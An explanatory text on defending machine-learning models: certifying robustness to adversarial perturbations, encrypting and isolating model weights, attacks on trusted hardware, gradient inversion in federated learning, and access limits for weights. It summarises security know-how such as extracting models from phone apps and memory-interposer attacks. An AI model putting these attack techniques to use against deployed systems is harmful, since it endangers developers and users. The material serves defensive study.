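The 100-feature classifier gives its example input a score of 0.5. If each feature can change by at most ε, all 100 together can lower the score by at most 100 × 0.1 × ε = 10ε. The worst possible score is therefore

0.5 − 10ε

This is positive for any ε below 0.05, so no attack of that size can flip the label. At ε = 0.1 the formula gives −0.5, which is the score the gradient-based attack reaches.

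This calculation is the simplest case of bound propagation. A program starts with the range of values that each input feature can take, works out the range of every value in the next layer, and continues to the output. If the right label has the highest score even in the worst case, the program has produced a certificate.

### Why deep networks are harder

With nonlinear layers, the calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones. For example, suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1 and feeds two ReLU units. One outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The score is 1.2 minus the sum of the outputs. At most one unit is active at a time, so the sum never exceeds 1 and the score never falls below 0.2.

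A program that tracks only the range of each unit's output doesn't account for the fact that the two units can't both output 1 at the same time. It calculates that each can output as much as 1 and that the worst score is 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8, so it can't certify the input even though the input is safe. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

Better programs keep track of how each unit depends on the input. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes how they enclose a ReLU unit's output between two straight lines. For a unit whose input z ranges from −1 to 1, the output never exceeds (z + 1)/2. Applying this bound to both units gives (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2. The x cancels, leaving 1, and the program arrives at the correct worst score of 0.2. The program passes these lines backwards through the network, much as backpropagation passes derivatives. According to *Bridging Control with Neural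 Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), this takes about as long as computing one gradient.

The lines leave gaps. At z = 0, the upper line allows an output of 0.5, but the unit outputs zero. For the lower line, any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and the program can use gradient ascent to find the slope that gives the tightest result. In a large network, the remaining gaps can still add up to more than the model's margin.

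Solvers close these gaps by branching. They split the problem into one case where a unit is active and another where it is inactive, and the unit is exactly linear within each case. In the example, if x is positive, the second unit outputs zero and the score is 1.2 − x, which is at least 0.2. The other case works the same way. A solver computes bounds for each case and splits any case it has not yet proved. It finishes when it has proved every case or found an input that changes the label, which is a real adversarial example.

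According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022), units that stay active, or stay inactive, for every perturbation within the budget do not need to be split into cases. Each of the other units can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. *Towards White Box Deep Learning* (2024) notes that complete certification is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every network.

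### What solvers could verify in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition that measures progress in these methods. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

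The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on four sets of tasks show how the tasks get harder as the network grows.

| Tasks | Weights per network | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
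| Predicting wear in aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | About 350 seconds | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small images, three training methods | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 30 seconds | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The overall success rate of 94% may not hold for inputs to an ordinary model, because nearly a third of the tasks involve text classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. The CIFAR-100 set, however, is harder than a random sample, since it leaves out images that simple bounds can certify.

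Six image classifiers give a better guide to the computing time that proofs need. Their developers used certified training, which lowers the worst-case loss that the bounds allow and so makes proofs easier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases. On the hardest of the six networks, it ran out of time for 1,433 of 10,000 images. Running those 1,433 images one after another would take about 400 hours and settle none of them.

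Some of the solvers' answers were also wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from the tool that finished fourth, and one from the winner. Because of rounding, a result very close to the decision boundary can also depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers eventually want solvers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Meanwhile, a developer who plans to rely on a certificate could run a second solver. Solvers are becoming easier to build. A team used an AI coding tool to write the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, and it settled 3,108 tasks with no recorded errors.

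### Networks that can change only slowly

Developers can avoid the search by building a network whose output can't change quickly. The Lipschitz constant K is the most the score can change per unit of L2 distance between inputs. If the score is s, no change to the input shorter than s/K, the certified radius, can bring the score to zero. For the 100-feature classifier, K is the Euclidean length of the list of weights, √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, so the certified radius is 0.5/1 = 0.5.

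For a deep network, multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid K, but often one too large to be useful. If each of 32 layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1.2, the product is about 340, and a score of 0.5 certifies a radius of only 0.0015. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this by building their network from orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances, and other operations that never increase them. K then stays at 1 however many layers the network has, and a single run of the model gives both the label and the certificate. They trained networks of up to two billion weights this way, while the largest competing network had 138 million.

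### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over a model's predictions on noisy copies of an input. It works with almost any model because it needs only the model's outputs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how large a change to the input the vote can withstand.

Suppose there are two classes, the noise on each feature is normal with standard deviation σ, and the model labels a noisy copy of x positive with probability p > 1/2. If an attacker shifts x by an L2 distance d, the noisy copies scatter around the new point. The certificate must hold for the worst model consistent with p.

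Cohen and colleagues show that this worst model has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. Only the noise along the shift then matters. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and let Φ⁻¹ reverse this, so that Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) = 1. For a share p of the copies to land on the positive side, the boundary must be at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. The attacker's shift uses up d of that distance, and the probability of a positive label falls to

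Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

This is more than one half, so the majority label stays positive, as long as d is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Every other model with the same p does at least as well, so R is a certified radius for any model.

On the 100-feature classifier with σ = 0.5, the noise in the score has standard deviation 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The original score of 0.5 is one standard deviation above zero, so p = 0.84 and R = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This radius is the true distance to the decision boundary, as Cohen and colleagues prove for every linear classifier. The attack that moves all 100 features by 0.1 has length √(100 × 0.1²) = 1.0, which is outside the certified radius, so its success does not contradict the proof.

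Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so the operator estimates it by counting the labels given to noisy copies and then uses a cautious lower limit. If the small classifier labels 841 of 1,000 copies positive, an operator who accepts a 0.1% risk of error can assume only that p is at least about 0.80, which certifies a radius of 0.42. If it labels the same share of 10,000 copies positive, the radius rises to about 0.48.

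Hu and colleagues, who developed a rival method, say that certifying an image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model. They also argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. This objection seems too strong, since every image classifier discussed here mislabels far more than 0.1% of ordinary images. The amount of computation is a more serious problem. A certificate from smoothing applies only to the majority vote, so an operator who deploys the original model without the noise has no guarantee. Keeping the guarantee in normal use requires a vote for each prediction, which also takes many runs.

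### Certified accuracy on standard image sets

Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because noise hides detail. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 cut ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. Newer designs are more accurate. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports ordinary accuracy of 72.3% on ImageNet and the certified figures in this table.

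| Images | Budget | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | Bounds and branching (Ladner and colleagues) | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | Bounds and branching (Ladner and colleagues) | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.14 | Limited Lipschitz constant (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.42 | Limited Lipschitz constant (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
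| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.75 | Smoothing (*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness*) | Up to 85.4% | 44.3% |
| ImageNet | L2, 0.14 | Limited Lipschitz constant (Hu and colleagues) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | Limited Lipschitz constant (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.5 | Smoothing (*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness*) | Up to 72.3% | 32.7% |

The L∞ and L2 rows are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 radius of 0.5 protects against changing all of them by the same amount only if that amount is below 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255.

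At the L∞ budget of 8/255, the best adversarially trained models keep about 75% accuracy under attack and about 94% on ordinary images. The certified network in the table has a proven accuracy of 35.5% under attack and 57.2% accuracy on ordinary images, so a developer who insists on proof at this budget gives up about 36 points of ordinary accuracy. Recent gains are small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) improves on the best earlier ReLU networks by 0.37 points on average. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is still lower than that of an older network with a limited Lipschitz constant.

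The gap is smaller at 2/255. The solver certified 66.0% of the images and ran out of time on 6.6%, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%.

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more images at a larger radius than the Lipschitz network does, but it requires many more runs of the model. Some versions add a diffusion model that removes the noise before classification. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that these versions achieve higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than its own method but take 9 to 12 times as long.

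### Should a certificate decide a release?

A better attack cannot overturn a correct certificate. That is a strong reason to use certificates when deciding whether to release a model, because many published defences failed when researchers re-tested them. A certificate also remains valid if someone steals the model's weights.

However, real attackers do not have to stay within the budget. Suppose a square sticker covers 3% of a 224 × 224 colour image and changes each colour value under it by 0.5. The L2 length of that change is about 34, more than 20 times the largest radius in the table. None of the certificates in the table covers such a sticker, a crop or a rephrased sentence.

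Certified accuracy is also an average over test inputs, but attackers can choose which input to start from. If 80% of inputs have certificates, an attacker with ten independent inputs has an 89% chance of having at least one without a certificate.

Operators can partly solve this second problem by computing a certificate for each input as it arrives. If an attacker altered the input but stayed within the budget, the original is within that distance of the altered version, so the certificate proves that both get the same label. The operator can send uncertified inputs to a human reviewer. Computing each certificate takes little computing time for a network with a limited Lipschitz constant but a lot with smoothing or branching.

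A certificate doesn't help against an attacker who exceeds the perturbation budget. Moving every feature of the 100-feature classifier by 0.2 takes the score from +0.5 to −1.5. The wrong label then has a certified radius of 1.5, three times the right label's radius before the attack.

Defenders of certification reply that the budget can cover other kinds of change besides a small change to every pixel. *CertMask* (2025) certifies image classifiers against square patches covering up to 3% of an ImageNet picture, a range that includes the sticker described above. The competition also has tasks on camera movement, slanted handwriting and rephrased text.

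These examples show that other budgets are possible, but the guarantees are still narrow. The camera tasks allow movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. For slanted handwriting, a second neural network generates the altered images, so the proof covers only the images that network can generate.

For text, researchers generate rephrasings of a sentence, convert each to a list of numbers with a language model, and find the smallest box that contains the results. A solver then proves that a small classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box. A new rephrasing may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers.

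The reply is most convincing for systems with few inputs, where a proof can cover whole regions instead of just the areas around test examples. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, and their properties apply to entire ranges of flight conditions. Another set of tasks concerns safety in control systems with two to six inputs and covers every state within fixed limits. The winner settled all 12 of these tasks, proving six and refuting six.

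Collins Aerospace, which supplied the tasks on wear in aircraft parts, says that new machine-learning products for safety-critical functions need high-assurance verification before aviation authorities will approve them. The properties to be checked in its tasks include limits on the output for given ranges of sensor readings and resistance to small changes in the input. In this setting, a counterexample is a sound reason to delay a release, and a proof is good evidence that the model has the property proved.

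For an image classifier open to the public, a certificate supports only a limited claim about resistance to attack. A developer can report the certified accuracy as a lower bound for perturbations up to a specified size, alongside results from attack tests with stickers, crops and other changes that the proof doesn't cover.

A company that screens uploads for malware would gain little from a certificate about small numerical changes. The design with no negative weights, described earlier, provides a more useful proof, which the company can verify by checking the sign of each weight.

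## What does encryption protect, and what does it leave exposed?

Few models have a certificate that covers the changes a real attacker would make, so developers also try to keep attackers from getting gradients at all. Encryption helps by hiding the weights. It can protect them at rest (stored on a disk), in transit (moving between machines) and in use (in memory while the model runs). Protecting them in use is by far the hardest, because a processor normally can't calculate with encrypted weights.

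### Stored files and network connections

An encryption program uses a secret key to turn a file into data that look random to anyone without the key. A thief who copies an encrypted file of weights can't use it to compute gradients without the key. Modern ciphers are strong enough that a sensible attacker will try to get the key or find an unencrypted copy rather than try to break the encryption.

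Unencrypted copies of a model's weights are easy to overlook. Training programs save the weights at regular intervals, and backups and test servers hold more copies. NCSC also warns about research environments that are less secure than the production system. An intruder who learns the model's architecture there can build a surrogate and use it to attack the production model.

Full-disk encryption protects the data on a disk that someone removes from a server. But while the server is running, the operating system decrypts files for any program with permission to read them, so an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may get the unencrypted weights. Encrypting the weights separately and keeping the key on another system makes this harder, provided the intruder cannot also request the key.

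Encryption doesn't hide the size of a file. If each weight takes two bytes, a 14-gigabyte file holds about seven billion weights, which narrows down the open models it could be derived from.

Encrypting a network connection gives the same protection against someone who intercepts the weights on their way to a server. The protection ends when the server decrypts them.

### Models inside phone apps

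A developer who puts a model in a phone app gives every customer the weights, encrypted or not. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found models in 1,468 of 46,753 Android apps collected from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. In 602 of these apps (41%), the models had no encryption, so anyone could download the app, unpack it and copy the weights. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models had encrypted models.

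An app has to decrypt its model before using it, and attackers can inspect the memory of their own phones. Sun and colleagues wrote a tool that monitors an app's memory and copies anything that looks like a model. They picked 82 apps that seemed to have encrypted models and got the machine-learning feature to run in 29. The tool recovered models from 18 of the 29, or 62% (the paper gives 66%). In many of the other apps, the researchers could not reach the feature, for instance because it required a local bank account.

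The 29 apps were not a random sample, since the researchers favoured widely used models. Even if they had been, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 77%. The tool was also deliberately simple, so a more skilled attacker would probably recover more.

Developers often buy models from the same suppliers, so stealing one model can affect many apps. The models from those 18 apps appeared with the same protection in 347 apps. Another encrypted model, which checks that a camera is looking at a live person and not a photograph, appeared in 81 apps. Anyone who extracted it could compute exact gradients for the face checks in all of them.

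Extra layers of encryption did not help much. One loan app encrypted each model, bundled the encrypted files and encrypted the bundle, but the tool still found the models in memory. A malware detector left its model unencrypted but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that the model uses. An attacker needs that list to know what to change in a file, and Sun and colleagues recovered it too.

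Newer results are mixed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, tried the same extraction method on several apps with encrypted models, and it failed on nearly half of the models. Some extracted files were incomplete, and in other cases the method did not recognise the decryption function. The researchers then improved the method and built a tool that extracts a model, changes its weights to add a hidden ownership mark, and puts it back. The tool worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81%), but most app models are unprotected, so this figure does not show how often it defeats encryption. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports a similar figure for another tool, DeMistify, which extracted models from apps and successfully ran 82.73% of them.

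There is less evidence about iPhones. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found 1,883 models in 334 of 2,907 apps, and noted a common belief that models on iPhones are inherently safer. It also found that the same app often contains different models on Android and iOS, so an attacker who extracts weights from the Android version may have only a surrogate for the iPhone model.

The most common file format for app models does not support backpropagation, but anyone with the weights and architecture can rebuild the model in a format that does. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on phone models, lists reconstructing the gradients as an established type of attack.

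Sun and colleagues told 12 major companies about the leaks. Five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models. If the file-sharing company from the earlier example encrypts the model in its desktop program, it may delay the first extraction, but one person who extracts the weights can publish them.

### Running a model inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area that keeps code and data encrypted in memory while they are in use, and the processor decrypts them only inside the chip. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. They are meant to keep out even the hypervisor, the program that runs the server's virtual machines. Nvidia offers similar protection on its graphics processors, which run most large models.

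This lets a developer run a model on a cloud company's server without showing the company the weights:

1. The cloud company starts a virtual machine that contains the serving program and the encrypted weights.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs a report containing it, using a key that only a genuine chip should have. This is called attestation.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.
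4. If they match, the key server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.

If someone alters the serving program so that it saves a plain copy of the weights, the fingerprint changes and the key server doesn't send the key. Attestation doesn't show that the original program is free of bugs, though, because a program that leaks weights through a programming error still has the expected fingerprint.

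Confidential computing now slows many uses only modestly. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss of throughput (work done per second) for language models on Nvidia's H100. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of about 1–3% with a carefully configured system and 30–40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work at the company Confidential.ai, so an independent test of the lower figure would be useful.

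Individual users may notice a larger delay. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that requests took about 21% longer with one language model and 27–30% longer with a larger one. Part of the delay is fixed for each operation, regardless of how many requests it serves. If protection adds 2 milliseconds to every batch, a batch that normally takes 10 milliseconds takes 20% longer, but one that normally takes 100 milliseconds takes only 2% longer. *EnclaveX* (2026) likewise found that the slowdown on Nvidia's H200 shrank as batches and inputs grew.

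Phones have trusted hardware too, but few apps run models in it. Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with models used the phone's graphics processor, which the trusted hardware cannot easily reach. Some designs protect only selected layers and run the rest of the model outside the trusted hardware, which leaves the weights of those other layers readable.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

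In 2025, several groups of researchers got around these protections by attaching a device to a server's memory. One attack, TEE.fail, used equipment costing under $1,000 to record the encrypted traffic between processor and memory (The Hacker News, 2025). The encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place looks the same each time, and an observer can learn to recognise it. The TEE.fail researchers recovered keys that sign attestation reports, including some from fully updated machines. They also showed how to use such keys to get around Nvidia's protection for graphics processors. There was no evidence that criminals had used the attack.

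*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that interferes with memory instead of reading it. A device built from $159 of parts makes a processor accept out-of-date data as current. Memory encryption cannot detect this because old data still decrypt correctly. On Intel's TDX, the researchers forged the fingerprint in an attestation report. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's system as more limited.

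A forged attestation report may do more to expose gradients than a brief look at memory. The developer's key server would accept the report and send the decryption key to the attacker's own virtual machine. The attacker would then have all the weights and could compute exact gradients without contacting the developer again.

The manufacturers say they never promised to stop physical attacks. AMD responded to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying it plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope. Intel repeated its earlier statement to the same effect in *TEE.fail* (2025). Both companies also said that DDRop was outside their threat models, and its discoverers say a simple software patch is not feasible.

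De Meulemeester and colleagues object that this technology is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can reach the servers. They add that someone could install the device while a server is being delivered, or that the police could compel access. The risk depends on where the model runs. Physical attacks are difficult in a guarded data centre, but a customer who runs a supplier's model on a server in its own building has all the physical access it needs, so trusted hardware is weak protection against that customer.

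Other attacks need no physical access, and manufacturers do fix those. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack, disclosed in April 2026, that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD listed firmware updates for it. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports two more attacks in November. Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, but it requires control of both the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the server. Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. AMD scheduled the remaining server updates for November and December, so a developer should set its key server to refuse machines with outdated firmware.

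Programmers are partly responsible for keeping a protected program's secrets from leaking. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) describes an attack in which a cloud host infers secrets from how a program uses shared parts of the processor, such as its cache. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its advice on how protected software should access memory.

Attestation can also fail when both the hardware and the report are genuine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research showing that an attacker can divert a connection so that a client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. A developer who sends decryption keys over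 such a connection would face the same risk.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption does not rely on the hardware, because the computer never decrypts the data. In a simple scheme, anyone can compute the encrypted sum of two encrypted numbers or multiply an encrypted number by an unencrypted one, but only the person with the key can read the result.

That is enough to run the 100-feature classifier. A user encrypts the features and sends them to the operator. The operator multiplies each encrypted feature by its weight, adds up the products and the constant, and returns an encrypted score, which the user decrypts to get 0.5. The operator learns neither the input nor the score.

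Deep networks are harder to run under homomorphic encryption because they contain nonlinear steps such as ReLU, which depends on whether a number is positive. Many schemes can only add and multiply, so developers replace these steps with polynomials that behave similarly. Each operation also adds a little error to the encrypted values, and the program needs slow extra steps to clear it before it ruins the result. The slowdown varies with the network and the scheme, but is commonly a factor of thousands or more on ordinary processors. Homomorphic encryption is therefore practical for small models and occasional predictions, but not for a large language model with many users.

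When only the user's input is encrypted, the operator still holds the weights unencrypted. A developer can instead encrypt the weights and run the model on another company's computers. That company then cannot compute exact gradients, even with physical access to the machines. However, the outputs are also encrypted, so the developer has to decrypt each one.

### An encrypted model still answers queries

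None of these methods is meant to change the model's answers. Encryption hides the exact gradient, but attackers can still estimate it from those answers or compute one on a surrogate model.

Homomorphic encryption can make it easier for an attacker to estimate the model's gradients. Picking the class with the highest score requires comparisons, which are slow on encrypted numbers, so a designer may prefer to send the user all the scores and let the user's computer pick. An attacker who queries the model as a user then gets the detailed output that NCSC advises operators to withhold.

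Hiding the weights still makes attacks harder. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so measuring the derivatives one at a time takes more than 150,000 queries. Better methods need far fewer, but their queries also go through the operator's system, where someone may notice them.

### Screening inputs that the operator cannot read

An attack is harder for the operator to notice if the operator cannot see users' inputs. Ordinary connection encryption does not cause this problem, because the operator's server decrypts each input on arrival and can check it.

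If inputs stay inside trusted hardware, the checks for attacks must run there too. An automatic filter can still refuse a suspicious file, but no analyst can open the file to check the filter's decision. Detecting a gradient-based attack often requires comparing new inputs with earlier ones to find hundreds that are nearly identical. An operator that promises to delete every input immediately cannot make that comparison. If the operator also publishes the code so that users can verify the promise, attackers can read the screening rules.

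With homomorphic encryption, the operator could compute an encrypted flag f, equal to 1 for a suspicious input and 0 otherwise, and return (1 − f) × score. A user who sends a suspicious input would get zero. But the flag is encrypted with the user's key, so the operator never learns that the input was suspicious and has no reason to suspend the account.

Even when inputs are encrypted, the operator can count the queries from each account and see when they arrive. That helps against an attacker who sends thousands of queries from one account, but not against one who submits a single adversarial example made on a surrogate model. Losing the ability to inspect inputs may be acceptable for a service where privacy matters more than preventing evasion, such as a private writing assistant, but it would be a serious loss for a malware scanner.

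### When the gradient is the secret

In federated learning, the aims of secrecy are almost reversed, because the participants all know the weights and want to hide their training data. Several hospitals, for example, might train one model without pooling their patients' records. A central server sends every hospital the current weights. Each hospital uses its own records to compute a gradient with respect to the weights and returns it, and the server uses the average of these gradients to update the model.

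The gradient can reveal those data, an attack known as gradient inversion. For a logistic classifier with one training example, the gradient has an exact formula. If p is the predicted probability of a positive label, y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and xᵢ is the i-th feature, then

derivative for weight i = (p − y) · xᵢ

derivative for the constant = p − y

Dividing the derivative for a weight by the derivative for the constant gives the feature value xᵢ. For example, if a hospital trains on one positive record with p = 0.62, the derivative for the constant is −0.38. If the derivative for some weight is −0.266, the server can divide it by −0.38 to get 0.7, the patient's value for that feature. Repeating this for every feature reconstructs the whole record.

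The same division works on the first layer of many deep networks, if a unit in that layer receives every feature and has its own constant. In other cases, the attacker can search for an input that would have produced the observed gradient g:

min over x′ of ‖ ∇_θ L(θ, x′, y′) − g ‖²

The attacker guesses an input x′ and a label y′, computes the gradient they would produce, and repeatedly adjusts x′ to bring that gradient closer to the observed one. This resembles the gradient matching that poisoners use, except that the attacker is trying to recover an unknown example.

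Larger batches make recovery harder because the gradient mixes the records together. If two records have the values 0.7 and 0.1 for a feature, and the model is equally wrong about both in the same direction, the division gives their average, 0.4. But mixing doesn't always protect a record, because a ReLU unit that is active for only one record in the batch passes back a gradient from that record alone.

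Encrypting the connection to the server doesn't prevent gradient inversion, since the server is the intended recipient and can carry out the attack itself.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 4, −1 and 6 for one weight. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the remainder after dividing by 100 is kept.

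| Hospital | Update | Shared with A | Shared with B | Shared with C | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | – | +13 | +70 | 87 |
| B | −1 | −13 | – | +38 | 24 |
| C | 6 | −70 | −38 | – | 98 |

The server adds 87, 24 and 98 to get 209. Dividing by 100 leaves a remainder of 9, which is the sum of the hospitals' updates, 4 − 1 + 6. If the secret numbers are random, each number the server receives is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, so on its own it reveals nothing about that hospital's update.

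If C disconnects before sending, the numbers that A and B shared with C no longer cancel. The server gets 87 + 24 = 111, or 11 modulo 100, although the true sum for A and B is 3. Practical systems therefore have participants share pieces of the secrets with one another in advance, so that the remaining participants can reconstruct the missing masks if there are enough of them.

The sum can still reveal an individual hospital's update. If B and C tell the server their updates, it can subtract them from 9 and obtain A's update, 4. A dishonest server may also be able to obtain A's update without their help by sending B and C altered models whose ReLU units never activate. Their updates for the earlier layers are then zero, so the sum for those layers is A's update. To prevent this, the hospitals can check that they all received the same model before they reply.

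Secure aggregation creates the same difficulty as encrypted inputs. The server cannot see individual updates, so it cannot check them for poisoning, and a malicious hospital can hide a harmful update in the sum.

### What added noise contributes

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the sum. Each participant first shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size, and the system then adds random noise to the total. The guarantee compares two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ only in one participant's contribution. For every set S of possible results of the procedure M,

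Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^κ · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ]

κ measures the permitted loss of privacy (its usual symbol is ε, which already stands for the perturbation budget). With κ = 1, a result that would have a 1% chance without a hospital's data can have at most a 2.7% chance with them. Practical versions often allow a small probability of exceeding this limit. κ grows with each round of training.

The noise reduces accuracy more when there are fewer participants. Suppose each participant limits its update to between −5 and 5, and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 10. With three hospitals, the noise in the average is 10/3, or about 3.3, which would be larger than most updates. With 10,000 phones, it is 0.001. Differential privacy therefore suits large groups much better than small ones, which have to choose between weaker privacy and a less accurate model.

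Adding noise works well with secure aggregation. If the server adds the noise, participants have to trust it with the exact sum. The phones can instead add noise before masking their updates, so the server never sees the sum without noise. If each of the 10,000 phones adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. If some phones drop out or cheat, the total contains less noise than planned.

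The size limit also restricts poisoning, since one malicious participant can shift each weight's total by at most 5 per round. Many of them acting together can still shift it by a large amount.

Neither method protects the finished model against adversarial examples. Every hospital in the example receives the weights each round, so a dishonest employee at any of them can compute exact gradients with respect to the input.

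## What do limits on access to weights and queries achieve?

Encryption keeps a model's weights from people without the key, but engineers still have to use the weights and users still have to get answers. Limiting engineers' access reduces the number of people who could leak the weights, which an attacker could use to compute the exact gradient. Limits on users increase the number of queries, and so the time and money, that an attacker needs to estimate a gradient or copy the model.

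### Fewer people, and two for every copy

Under the principle of least privilege, an engineer who only needs to run a model can send it inputs but can't read the weights file. Separation of duties divides a risky action among several people, so the person who requests a copy of the weights can't also approve the request.

Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of being willing to leak the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is willing is 63% with 100 such people and 18% with 20. If copying the weights requires two of those 20 people to act together, the chance that at least two are willing is 1.7%. The real improvement from requiring two people is probably smaller, because an attacker who has bribed one employee can ask them whom to approach next, or have them trick an honest colleague into approving the copy.

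Access logs record who opened the weights and when. They deter employees who know about them and help the company trace a leak, but they don't prevent one.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, recommends stricter limits for the most capable models. Even authorised employees should reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard. The software must tightly limit what employees can request, because someone could copy all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns one at a time. Another option is to let researchers run any code on the server but cap the data that leaves it, for example at 400 kilobytes an hour.

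The cap works because the largest models are very large. At 400 kilobytes an hour, about 3.5 gigabytes can leave in a year, well under 1% of a one-terabyte model. A malware classifier with a million weights might take up only 4 megabytes, which could leave in ten hours. RAND limits its advice to large language models and similar systems, and acknowledges that capping output may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. For a small classifier, a company has to rely on limiting who can read the file.

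An interface can also keep the weights secret and still give out gradients. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests an interface that runs backpropagation on request and returns the gradient with respect to the input. A researcher using it can't copy the model, but can craft adversarial examples as precisely as someone who has the weights. RAND would open this interface only to trusted researchers. A company that offers it should log requests for gradients as carefully as requests for the weights.

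### Security levels and known leaks

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added limits on access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Permissions tied to job roles; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers; hardware keys for signing in; searches for stray copies |
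| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant software; two people to approve sensitive code; at most 20 people able to make copies |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | A hardware cap on all data leaving the weights' servers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Supervised access for everyone; storage on a completely isolated network |

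These levels come from the literature and from interviews with more than 30 experts, not from measured break-in rates. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or infeasible.

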